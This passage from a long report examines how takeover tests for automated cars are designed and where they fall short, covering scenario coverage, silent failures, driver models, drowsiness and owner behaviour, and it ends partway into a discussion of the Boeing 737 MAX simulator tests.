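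A test would need far fewer people to reveal a poor success rate than to show a high one. If the true rate were 99 percent, three or more failures among the first 50 participants would happen in only about one test in 70. A manufacturer with that result would have good reason to stop and redesign the handover, while one with 50 successes would still need to test about 250 more people to show a 99 percent rate.

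## Which edge cases are tested and which are missed

Engineers have to choose a few scenarios to represent everything the car may encounter on the road. A test with 300 drivers can show how people cope with one emergency, but not how they would cope with a different one, so recruiting more people will not reveal a dangerous situation that the engineers left out.

### Where scenarios come from

Engineers can draw scenarios from four sources, each with its own gap:

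- **The system's stated limits.** If the manual warns that the car can't drive through road works, engineers stage a takeover before road works. This covers only the limits that the manufacturer knows about.
- **Hazard analysis.** Engineers can include faults that have never happened, but only those that someone thinks of.
- **Crash and near-crash records.** Safe-D (2021), an American university research programme, used records from SHRP 2, a large study of everyday driving, to model how drivers brake and steer. These events really happened, but mostly to people who were driving themselves, so they include few mistakes by automation.
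- **Systematic variation.** Engineers take one scene and change the speed, traffic or visibility. This can reveal a bad combination that nobody expected, but only within a scene that is already on the list.

### One stopped vehicle, 768 tests

Suppose engineers want to test a takeover before a stopped vehicle, and vary five things.

| What varies | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 60, 80, 100 or 120 km/h | 4 |
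| Traffic in the next lane | None, light or dense | 3 |
| Visibility | Clear day, night, heavy rain or fog | 4 |
| Driver's task | None, film on the car's screen, phone in the hand or book | 4 |
| Time budget | 4, 6, 8 or 10 s | 4 |

That makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 768 combinations. To test each combination on 20 people, with each person facing only one, the manufacturer would need 15,360 people. Adding three road shapes (straight, left bend and right bend) would triple that number.

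Engineers can avoid most of this work by testing every pair of values instead of every full combination. Sixteen well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair, such as fog with phone use or phone use with dense traffic. The table assumes 20 people per test, 90 minutes per person, and one simulator running 40 hours a week.

| What the set covers | Tests | People | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|---|
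| Every pair of values | 16 | 320 | 12 weeks |
| Every group of three values | 64 | 1,280 | 48 weeks |
| Every full combination | 768 | 15,360 | 11 years |

The smallest set of tests can miss a danger that arises only when three conditions occur together, such as fog, phone use and a six-second time budget. Visibility, task and time budget alone have 64 combinations, and the set's 16 tests can include at most a quarter of them.

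Some combinations are impossible. For example, a car that detects obstacles only 150 metres ahead can't give its driver six seconds' warning at 120 km/h. Ruling out all such cases would leave 336 of the 768 combinations, and testing those in full would still take almost five years.

Researchers also leave some combinations of conditions untested. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied takeovers before road works, testing 32 of the 128 possible combinations of eight warnings, four time budgets and four tasks. They chose the 32 so that every pair of values from different factors occurred. This design measures the average effect of each factor well, but one of the 96 untested combinations could be much worse than those averages suggest.

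### What published experiments use

The review by Soares and colleagues lists the events used in its 36 simulator papers. The table shows how many papers used each of the most common events, and some papers used several.

| Event | Papers |
|---|---|
| Blocked lane, road works or lane reduction | 20 |
| Missing or faded lane markings | 9 |
| Slow or braking vehicle ahead | 7 |
| Sensor failure or system shutdown | 6 |
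| Poor visibility in bad weather | 5 |
| Another vehicle cutting in | 4 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or dog crossing | 3 |

The focus on blocked lanes makes experiments easier to compare, but leaves little evidence on other situations, such as how people take over when a cyclist crosses. The evidence on weather is also thin. Most of these papers combined weather with another event, and the two that examined it more fully had conflicting results. Fog made takeovers worse in one, while drivers in the other reacted faster in rain, perhaps because they tried harder to watch the road.

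In 29 of the 36 papers, the car always issued a takeover request. In six it never did, and one paper tested both. TU Dresden (2022), which worked with the vehicle inspection company DEKRA, puts the share of published papers that cover system failures without a prompt even lower, at under ten percent. The two counts probably cover different sets of papers, but both suggest that researchers have concentrated on cases in which the car detects that the driver needs to take over.

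Drivers are also likely to do better in these cases. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by DeGuzman and colleagues in which one group of drivers met a known limit of the system and the other met a malfunction. The drivers who met the known limit had been watching the road more beforehand and took over sooner.

### How the type of scenario changes the takeover

If takeover scenarios fall into a few types, testing one of each might be enough. In *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Takeovers in Different Scenarios*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with eight events in a fixed-base simulator. Drivers had to stay in their lane in four of the events, such as missing lane markings on a bend, and change lanes in the other four, such as a stranded vehicle or a construction barrier.

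Forty students, aged 23 on average, each faced four events of one type, in urban areas at 35 mph and on highways at 60 mph. The takeover request always came 100 metres before the obstacle or bend, which gave drivers 6.4 seconds in urban areas and 3.7 seconds on highways.

| | Stay in lane, urban | Stay in lane, highway | Change lanes, urban | Change lanes, highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 2.87 s | 3.24 s | 2.05 s | 1.78 s |
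| Mean peak acceleration | 3.79 m/s² | 2.70 m/s² | 3.44 m/s² | 6.56 m/s² |
| Mean of the lowest time to collision | – | – | 1.63 s | 0.41 s |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Drivers who had to change lanes on a highway responded fastest and crashed most. The average time to collision of 0.41 seconds leaves out the four crashes, so it understates the danger.

The highway also made lane changes more violent but made staying in the lane smoother, probably because the highway bends were gentler. Averaging the two types gives a peak acceleration of 4.6 m/s² on highways and 3.6 m/s² in urban areas, which hides these opposite effects, so testing each factor separately is not enough.

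Du and colleagues found no significant differences among the four events of each type, which supports letting one event represent the others. But only 20 people faced each event, so the experiment could have missed sizeable differences. It also can't show what made highway lane changes so risky, because the higher speed always occurred with the shorter time budget.

### Failures without a warning

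In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied silent failures during partial automation. Thirty people travelled along a simulated motorway at 70 mph in the University of Leeds' moving simulator. The automation switched off without warning twelve times per person, and each time the steering wheel turned by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to drift very slightly.

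In one drive, participants watched the road and read roadside signs aloud. In the other, they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen. They took over after all 360 failures, in about 1.5 seconds on average without the touchscreen task and 2.2 seconds with it. (The results section attaches these two averages to the wrong conditions, but its explanation makes clear that the task slowed people down.)

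In 50 of the 356 cases with complete data, the centre of the car crossed into another lane before the driver switched the automation back on. Of these, 35 happened with the touchscreen task and 15 without it. Drivers took over sooner on bends (1.52 seconds) than on straight roads (2.41 seconds), yet 32 of the 50 lane departures happened on bends, where the car leaves its lane faster.

The participants knew from the instructions that the automation would fail without warning, which gave them an advantage over most owners. They also got faster with practice, taking 2.21 seconds to respond to the first failure in a series and 1.57 seconds to the third. Louw and colleagues caution that drivers in real traffic may respond more slowly because they don't expect a failure, although real danger could also make them more alert.

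Drivers who are watching the road may also fail to respond safely. Louw and colleagues cite a test-track study by Victor and colleagues in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary obstacle even though they were looking at it.

Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, compared silent failures with announced ones in a simulator, at two levels of urgency. Without an alert, drivers took over only slightly later on average, but they then came closer to a collision and manoeuvred more violently, by margins large enough to matter for safety.

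### Late requests, double faults and misleading displays

A request can also come too late. Soares and colleagues found time budgets from 1.7 to 60 seconds in the papers they reviewed. At 120 km/h, a driver who brakes instantly at 8 m/s² needs a budget of 2.1 seconds to stop before the obstacle, so nobody could avoid it by braking alone with only 1.7 seconds. A test with that speed and budget should instead check whether the car brakes by itself, and whether a startled driver who grabs the wheel interrupts the braking.

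Several faults can occur together, and a list of 50 single faults yields 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three. Many pairs are harmless or extremely unlikely, but some share a cause. Low sun, for example, can blind the camera and also make the warning on the instrument panel hard to read. Testing pairs with a shared cause first would be more useful than picking pairs at random. With combined faults, the driver may also have to make sense of several alerts at once, as the pilots did in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

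A misleading display makes a silent failure harder to notice. In the Leeds experiment, the dashboard correctly showed that the automation was off. In the drive without the touchscreen task, the display and steering wheel drew 19 percent of drivers' fixations before the failure and 33 percent in the two seconds after it. If the car had failed to detect its own error, the display would still have shown the automation as on, which would have reassured drivers who looked at it. A harder test would leave the "on" symbol lit while the car drifts.

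Engineers can look for situations missing from their list of test scenarios by asking people who did not develop the car to invent others and keep them secret until the test. If these produce many more failures than the manufacturer's own scenarios, the manufacturer's list probably leaves out important dangers.

### How a software driver builds up evidence

Simulated drivers can cover combinations too numerous to test with people. A computer can run each of the 768 versions of the stopped-vehicle scenario 10,000 times, as long as it has a believable rule for when the driver responds.

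One such rule is evidence accumulation, which psychologists first developed to explain how people make simple decisions. For a driver approaching a stopped vehicle, it works as follows:

1. The vehicle ahead appears to grow. Its rate of growth divided by its apparent size is one divided by the time to collision, so the signal is 0.1 per second when the vehicle is ten seconds away and 0.5 when it is two seconds away.
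2. The model adds up this signal from moment to moment, for as long as the driver is looking.
3. Random noise makes the total rise faster on some occasions than on others, which is why the same driver doesn't always respond at the same time.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver decides to brake.
5. After a short delay for moving the foot, the car starts to brake.

Without the noise and the foot movement, the total after *t* seconds is

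*ln(T / (T − t))*

where *T* is the time to collision at the start. If the threshold is 1, the driver responds after 63 percent of the available time.

| Time to collision at the start | Driver responds after | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 3.2 s | 1.8 s |
| 7 s | 4.4 s | 2.6 s |
| 10 s | 6.3 s | 3.7 s |

At 120 km/h, hard braking must start with at least 2.1 seconds left, so the simulated driver crashes in the first case and stops in the other two. If the driver in the seven-second case looks at a tablet for the first three seconds, only 1.5 seconds are left when the total reaches the threshold, and the car hits the obstacle.

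Mole and colleagues found a similar pattern for steering in their silent-failure experiment. For each extra second the drifting car would have taken to leave its lane, drivers responded 0.64 seconds later and had 0.36 seconds more to spare. Mole and colleagues suggest that a small error over a long time may add up to the same evidence as a large error over a short time. The threshold of 1 used above gives nearly the same proportions, but it was chosen for convenience and not measured from braking.

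In a 2019 review of takeover experiments and driver models, Anthony McDonald and colleagues concluded that drivers respond to a takeover much as they do to an emergency in manual driving, but with a delay. This finding encouraged researchers to adapt existing models of manual braking and steering instead of building new ones.

### A model that adapts to each driver

The 2026 model by Sun and colleagues covers what happens after the driver takes control. Its software driver learned by trial and error in simulated traffic, and the researchers then gave it three human weaknesses. It misjudges distances, more so for vehicles further away. It is especially averse to vehicles that approach fast. Its actions take effect up to two seconds late.

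The model adjusts the strength of these weaknesses to fit the real driver. It compares 20 possible settings with the last half second of driving, gives more weight to those that match best, and predicts the next three seconds. If it predicts a collision, it issues a warning.

To test it, the researchers recorded 1,312 simulated takeovers by 41 people aged 20 to 35. The car was travelling at 100 km/h towards road works in the left-hand lane, and participants had to brake to take control and then move right into slower traffic. The paper's figures imply about 350 collisions, or more than one takeover in four. The table shows how many of 200 randomly chosen collisions each method predicted.

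| Method | At least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive model | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Same kind of software driver without human weaknesses | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Assumption that every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

In one recorded case, the driver braked about one second after the takeover request, with about 190 metres left. More than nine seconds later, while changing lanes, the driver collided with a vehicle approaching from behind. The adaptive model predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened.

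The results are good evidence that accounting for human weaknesses improves the prediction, but not that the warnings would be useful in a car. All 200 cases ended in a collision, so a device that warned all the time would have scored 100 percent. Measuring the rate of false alarms would require including takeovers that ended safely.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the inferred weaknesses matched unusual eye movements. When the model inferred unusually poor judgement of distance, an abnormal eye signal occurred at the same time in more than three quarters of cases on average. However, any overlap counted as a match, and one of the eye-movement rules labels about a third of all moments abnormal, so some matches would occur by chance. The model also missed about half of the abnormal eye signals.

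The model requires the driver's first actions as input, so it can't predict whether someone will respond to a takeover request at all. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it mainly on one type of situation and that it needs testing with more varied drivers and vehicles.

### Predictions outside the data

Sceptics can object that researchers fit these models to ordinary takeovers, while manufacturers need predictions for rare ones. The formula that Mole and colleagues fitted to their drivers' responses illustrates the problem:

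*time to spare = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time until the car leaves its lane*

The formula describes the failures in the experiment well but gives impossible results for much more sudden ones. For a failure that takes five seconds to push the car out of its lane, it predicts a plausible 2.1 seconds to spare. For one that takes half a second, it predicts 0.51 seconds to spare, which would mean that the driver responded before the failure began.

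Models based on how people perceive danger should do better, but several may fit the same data. Mole and colleagues describe research by Piccinini and colleagues on silent failures of adaptive cruise control, in which drivers braked later than in manual driving. A manual braking model could reproduce the delay if either evidence built up more slowly or drivers ignored the growth they expected to see because they thought the car would brake.

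The table compares simple versions of these two explanations, based on the accumulation rule above. In both, the driver has 1.6 seconds left if the failure begins ten seconds before a collision. In the second, the driver ignores the apparent growth of the vehicle ahead until it is ten seconds away, then counts only growth above that level.

| Time to collision at the start | Time left if evidence builds slowly | Time left if the driver ignores expected growth |
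|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.6 s | 1.1 s |
| 10 s | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 20 s | 3.2 s | 1.6 s |

An experiment that gives drivers 10 seconds' notice can't distinguish the two explanations. With 20 seconds' notice, a driver at 120 km/h would stop in time under the first explanation but crash under the second.

A model can also get only part of the driver's response right. According to Mole and colleagues, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues used a popular model of manual steering to predict how drivers recover from silent failures. The model reproduced the car's path but not how drivers turned the wheel.

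Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be right everywhere to be useful, because engineers can use it to find suspicious combinations and then test those with people. Of the 768 versions of the stopped vehicle, they might test the ten with the most simulated crashes. They should also test a few chosen at random from those the model rates as safe, because missing a real danger is worse than running an unnecessary test. Ten suspicious and six random combinations would need 320 people, as many as the set that covers every pair.

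This is a convincing use of models for choosing tests, but it doesn't justify replacing the tests with models, especially for drivers who fall asleep or misunderstand the display. A model of how people judge distance doesn't describe either problem.

### How to tell whether a set is adequate

A manufacturer could check its choice of scenarios by predicting the results of new ones. Outsiders would write, say, ten scenarios, and the manufacturer would publish the crash rate it expects in each before testing a new group of people. If the predictions were close, the original tests would probably represent the new situations well. If drivers crashed far more often than predicted in even one scenario, the manufacturer would have to find out what it contained that the others lacked.

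Records from cars in service could show how much is missing from the list. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types of event that have occurred exactly once:

*share of future events of a new type ≈ types seen once / all events seen*

If a manufacturer sorts 20,000 takeover requests by cause and 60 causes appear only once, about 0.3 percent of future requests will have a cause not yet in its records. A fleet that issues 1,000 requests a day would then have about three requests with new causes each day. The manufacturer would have to set its categories in advance, because broader categories make the list look more complete. It would also have to judge how dangerous the new situations were likely to be, since the estimate covers only how often they occur.

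Silent failures would not appear in a list of takeover requests. To find them, the manufacturer would have to search its records for crashes and for moments when drivers suddenly braked or steered without a request, then work out whether the automation had made a mistake. Near misses in which nobody reacted would still be hard to find.

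## Whether test participants behave like everyday users

People who sign up for a takeover test expect something to happen within the hour, whereas an owner may go years without an emergency. If a car in automated mode meets a blocked lane once every 100,000 km, as in the earlier example, an owner who uses the automation for five hours a week at 100 km/h will meet one about every four years. Even a test with the right scenarios and enough people could overestimate how well owners take over, because its participants are alert and have just practised.

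Owners also have some advantages, since they know their own car, are in real danger if they respond late, and stay familiar with the controls through routine takeover requests at motorway exits. Whether they do better or worse than test participants therefore depends on how strongly practice, expectation, tiredness and trust affect a takeover.

### The first takeover in a session

In experiments that compared a first takeover with a second, Zhang and colleagues found that people took over about one second faster the second time. They may have learned how the request and the controls work, or they may have expected another request. In a few other experiments, people could predict the request from its regular timing, the traffic or the weather. They were about half a second faster, so expectation alone seems to matter.

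An average over repeated takeovers mostly describes people who have already had practice. Suppose 20 drivers each take over nine times, as in Delft, and need 4.0 seconds the first time and 3.0 seconds every time after that. The average is 3.1 seconds, almost a second less than they needed the first time. Averaging can distort crash rates even more. If four of the 20 drivers crash on their first attempt and nobody crashes later, the crash rate is about 2 percent across all takeovers but 20 percent for first takeovers, which is the risk for an owner who meets that emergency once in the life of the car.

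Researchers can avoid this by reporting first takeovers separately. But most participants have already heard the takeover request during practice, so the first recorded takeover is rarely their first. Airlines have a similar problem when pilots know that a simulator session will include an emergency.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments by Volvo researchers on what people do when a car that has driven well for half an hour fails to deal with an obstacle. The experiments involved 106 drivers, and the best-known result comes from 76 of them. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the videos of these 76 drivers in more detail.

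The car, a Wizard-of-Oz Volvo XC90, followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The researchers presented it as partially automated, so participants had to supervise it. Sixty of them received classroom training and 16 received written instructions, which covered the system's limitations with examples such as objects in the lane. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

After 30 minutes, the test car came over a crest and a stationary car or a garbage bag appeared in the lane, about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the test car was about three seconds from hitting the obstacle. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the obstacle.

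| Group | Drivers who hit the obstacle | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Could take their hands off | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Obstacle was a car | 8 of 30 | 27% |
| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 13 of 46 | 28% |
| Reported high trust that the car would cope | 21 of 46 | 46% |
| Reported medium or low trust | 0 of 30 | 0% |

All but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel.

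Victor and colleagues argue that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to avoid it. In interviews or questionnaires after the drive, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although they had been told that it might not. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake or steer don't become alarmed until the obstacle looks larger. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and those with low trust 1.9 seconds before. At 70 km/h, those times correspond to 21 and 37 metres from the obstacle.

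The link between trust and crashing is less certain than it looks in the table, because drivers rated their trust after the event. Those who had just hit an obstacle may have remembered trusting the car more than they had. As in other Wizard-of-Oz tests, some participants may also have assumed that someone would step in. With 76 drivers, the true crash rate in this situation could be from 19 to 39 percent.

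### How far the result applies to Level 3

The result suggests that silent failures could be a serious danger in Level 3 cars. The Volvo participants crashed even though they knew they had to supervise. A Level 3 driver is right to expect the car to act, and one who is reading would first have to notice the obstacle.

The result is much weaker evidence about takeovers that begin with a timely request. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, contrasts it with Volvo's traffic-cone experiment, in which nobody crashed. She thinks the early request is the most likely reason, but 17 successes out of 17 only support a true success rate of at least about 84 percent.

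A driver's expectations could still delay their response to a takeover request. Someone who trusts the car may look up, see that it is still steering, and conclude that there is no hurry. Researchers could check for this by asking everyone who responds late what they expected the car to do.

### Long drives and drowsiness

Most takeover tests reveal little about tired drivers. Zhang and colleagues thought drowsiness and the length of the automated drive probably affect takeover time, but had to leave both out of their analysis because so many papers did not report them. In the few experiments where people had their eyes closed before the takeover request, they took about 1.2 seconds longer to regain control than alert people with no other task.

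People can become drowsy even if they don't arrive short of sleep. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, fell asleep involuntarily more often and reacted more slowly when they supervised a self-driving vehicle than when they drove manually. A Level 3 driver may stay more alert, because a film or a game is more interesting than watching a car drive itself.

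When every participant is asked to take over after the same number of minutes, some are nodding off and others are wide awake, and the average describes neither group. An experiment for German insurers therefore varied the timing by driver. According to UDV's *Tiredness and level 3 –automated driving*, trained observers rated the tiredness of 60 participants aged 18 to 87. The takeover event began after about an hour for rested participants, but for those who had slept too little it began when they showed signs of tiredness, such as closing their eyes for about a second. *Asleep at the automated wheel*, an article on what appears to be the same experiment, suggests that cars may need to monitor fatigue or give drivers something to do.

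### Waking up to a takeover request

Level 3 drivers are not allowed to sleep, but some will. In an online study by Tomzig, Edelmann and colleagues, *The potential of napping in automated driving and user preferences*, 40 percent of respondents intended to sleep during automated driving. Experiments in which drivers are woken from sleep are mostly meant for more advanced cars, in which sleeping would be allowed, but they also indicate what to expect from a Level 3 driver who dozes off.

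In *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021) tested 31 people in an advanced simulator and used brain recordings to confirm that they were asleep. Fifteen seconds after waking, participants made more driving errors than when they were alert. They had great difficulty staying in their lane for the first three minutes, in which a car at 120 km/h travels six kilometres. They drove more slowly than usual for at least ten minutes, perhaps to compensate.

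An earlier experiment by Wörle and colleagues suggested that 60 seconds should be enough for a takeover after sleep, according to a summary in *Resync* (2021). Reactions were still about three seconds slower than normal. Both results can be true if people can take the wheel safely within a minute but need longer to recover fully.

Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic naps in automated driving*, asked whether shorter naps would solve the problem, as they are meant to for airline pilots. They invited 24 people to a simulator on three evenings, after a night of no more than about four hours' sleep. Participants napped in a reclined driver's seat until a takeover request woke them after 20, 40 or 60 minutes. The simulated car was then on a straight road without traffic, and they had 30 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel before driving through a town.

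People took longer to press the button after longer naps, but they did not make more driving errors. Errors depended on how deeply they had been sleeping:

| Sleep just before the request | Takeover time | Driving errors |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Clearly longer than when awake | No clear increase |
| Stable or deep | Perhaps longer, but not significantly | More than when awake |

A test that measured only takeover time would therefore flag light sleepers and miss the people who drove worst. A second paper on the experiment, *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), reports that people woken from stable or deep sleep had a raised heart rate while their brain activity still resembled sleep. A car that used heart rate to measure alertness could classify a stressed, half-asleep driver as alert.

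People take far longer to regain control when nobody hurries them. Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) let nine people nap during 33 simulated drives and set no deadline for taking over. Participants took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most. These times show what people find comfortable rather than what they can do in an emergency.

Regulation 157's availability check gives little protection against a driver falling asleep, because once its warning wakes them, they may pass within seconds by blinking, turning their head and touching the wheel. If the car then had to hand over control, the driver might still be in the three minutes in which Wörle's participants struggled to stay in their lane.

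### Months of ownership

There is much less evidence about owners who have used their cars for weeks or months. No public study seems to have followed owners of Level 3 cars from their first week to their sixth month and recorded how their attention changed. The available evidence is indirect and comes mostly from partial automation.

In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, researchers interviewed Tesla owners about how they used the two systems. Some said that with Autopilot they kept their hands off the wheel for longer than the car allows and used devices to defeat its check for hands on the wheel. One said they rarely held the wheel because they knew the system was safe. The interviews show that some owners behave like this, but not how many do or how long it took them to start.

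Crash investigations provide similar evidence. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that investigators have named drivers' overreliance on automation as a contributing factor in crashes involving Level 2 cars. It also cites the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian while the backup driver was watching television on her phone. Investigators examine only trips that ended in a crash, so they can't tell how often inattentive drivers avoid one.

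Trust can also fall with experience. An owner whose car brakes for no reason will probably watch it more closely, and Pipkorn and colleagues expect less precise lane keeping to have the same effect. If so, a software update that makes the car drive more smoothly could also make its owner less attentive. A takeover test from before the update would then overestimate how ready owners are to take over, even if the takeover request and the controls stayed the same.

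### Making participants more like owners

Supporters of tests before release can answer many of these points by changing the test. Giving each person a single surprise, as BMW did, removes the benefit of earlier takeovers, but people may still wonder why they are in a simulator. Researchers can make them less suspicious by presenting the session as a study of comfort, then explain the real purpose afterwards.

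A longer drive gives boredom and drowsiness time to develop. The extra time is manageable, since adding an hour to each 90-minute session would lengthen a 299-person test in one simulator from 11 weeks to 19. The Volvo result suggests that some people trust a car too much after only half an hour of faultless driving, so a longer drive can reproduce part of an owner's overconfidence. But people become drowsy faster in a simulator than on the road, so the test may exaggerate how tired owners get.

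Repeated sessions over several days would let the novelty wear off if most of them were uneventful. In Tomzig and colleagues' experiment, every session included a practice takeover and ended with a real one, so participants had good reason to expect the next. It would be better to run ten one-hour sessions with an emergency only in the last. With 299 people, that would take about a year and a half in one simulator. Some participants would also drop out, and those who stayed might be more conscientious than the average owner.

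Even after ten sessions, participants would know researchers were watching. They would also be fairly rested if the sessions took place during the day, unlike a car owner driving home after a night shift.

### Monitoring instead of predicting

A manufacturer can also try to make owners behave more like test participants by monitoring them. For Level 2, ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) divides a driver's readiness into three parts: being available, which includes being alert and physically able to act; being engaged in the driving; and intending to intervene. A camera can detect closed eyes or a turned head, but not what the driver expects the car to do. In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 28 percent still crashed.

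Monitoring over a longer period may be more informative. Tivesten and colleagues, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, analysed how the Volvo participants behaved in the half hour before the obstacle appeared. Participants were more likely to crash if they looked at the road too little, stared at the centre of the road, or responded slowly to reminders. About 70 percent of those who crashed had looked at the road too little. A Level 3 car couldn't use that sign, because its driver is allowed to look away. Slow responses to reminders might still be useful, if manufacturers first find out how often safe drivers respond slowly too.

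If the car switches the automation off when it detects that its driver is unfit, it hands control to someone unfit to drive. It would be safer for the car to keep driving, try to wake the driver and, if that fails, stop in a safe place. The car could then disable automated driving for the rest of the day. That would discourage misuse, but it might also lead an exhausted owner to drive home manually, which could be more dangerous than letting the car continue.

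ISO lists what a manufacturer should consider when validating a monitoring system: how drivers misbehave without it, how well it corrects them, whether the car and the monitoring together are safe in rare situations, and how they affect safety in everyday use. Engineers can study the first three before release, but the last only once customers are using the car.

### A surprise test for owners

The most direct way to compare owners with test participants would be to send owners an unexpected takeover request. A manufacturer could recruit new owners and randomly assign half to receive one test request in their first week and the other half to receive one after six months. The car would issue the request only on a dry, straight and nearly empty stretch of motorway, while the automation was working normally. A third group would face the same situation in a simulator with the same car's controls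 and warning.

If the owners with six months' experience responded as quickly as the new owners and the simulator group, critics would have to drop much of this objection, at least for routine requests. To detect an increase from 2 to 5 percent in the share of drivers who don't respond within ten seconds, the researchers would need about 600 owners in each group. That is too many for most laboratories but a small fraction of a manufacturer's customers.

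Owners would have to agree to take part, and agreeing would warn them that a test was coming. If they consented when they bought the car and the request could come at any time in the following year, most would probably have stopped thinking about it after a few months. The researchers would also have to protect people who had not consented, such as passengers and other drivers, in case a startled owner swerved. If the owner didn't respond, the car would have to cancel the request and keep driving, unless its monitoring suggested that the owner was asleep or ill. It should not stop in a motorway lane because of an invented problem. False requests must also stay rare, or owners may start to ignore real ones.

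These limits rule out staging an emergency on a public road. Researchers could instead invite the same owners to a test track after six months, tell them the visit is about comfort, and reveal a foam obstacle ahead as they drive their own cars. This would test people with real habits in a real emergency manoeuvre, although they would know they were on a track. Pipkorn and colleagues doubt that researchers can make such experiments much more realistic without the risk of a crash raising ethical problems.

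## Evidence from aviation, nuclear power and AI agents

Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would counter a fault in an automatic system within seconds, and it tested their response in simulators. Two crashes killed 346 people after crews did not respond as Boeing had expected. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on people as a backup for much longer than car makers have, and both have learned that a successful test can miss problems.

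### The automatic trim system

The larger engines of the 737 MAX tended to push its nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser at the tail. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the original version worked:

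1. While a pilot flew by hand with the flaps retracted, a sensor measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
4. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it in normal flight. To stop it for good, pilots had to flip two cutout switches and then trim the aircraft by hand.

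Boeing expected pilots to treat such a fault as a runaway stabiliser, a problem they already knew, and to deal with it within four seconds. The figure came from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. A review by several aviation authorities later found no studies to support that guidance, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

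Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", and that rating did not require a backup sensor. As with the controllability classes for cars, an optimistic assumption about how people would respond led to a weaker safety requirement for the system.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and had less power over the stabiliser, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing gave MCAS more power in 2016, raising the maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and allowed it to act at lower speeds.

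### What the simulator tests left out

To test the pilots' response, Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. They did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause this movement in a real aircraft, so the test left out the other alerts the fault would set off.

| What the pilots noticed | Boeing's simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, nose dropping, heavier controls | Yes | Yes |
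| Control column shaking to warn of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagreed | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagreed | No | Yes |

The alerts missing from the simulator indicated different problems, each with its own checklist. Pilots in the simulator had one problem to recognise, while pilots in the air first had to work out which of several to deal with. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It compared the accidents with the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

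The test pilots presumably also knew which system they were assessing, whereas most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had removed it from their manual with the FAA's permission.

Car makers could easily repeat Boeing's omission. In many takeover experiments, a computer plays a tone at a set moment and the dashboard shows no other warnings. If a real camera failure also disabled emergency braking and lane keeping, the driver might see three warnings at once. Engineers can avoid the problem by feeding a false sensor reading into the simulated car and letting its own software produce the warnings.

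### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing also had a warning from a simulator session, which one of its engineers described in an e-mail to colleagues in November 2012. Two test pilots had dealt with a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switches and judged the result "catastrophic".

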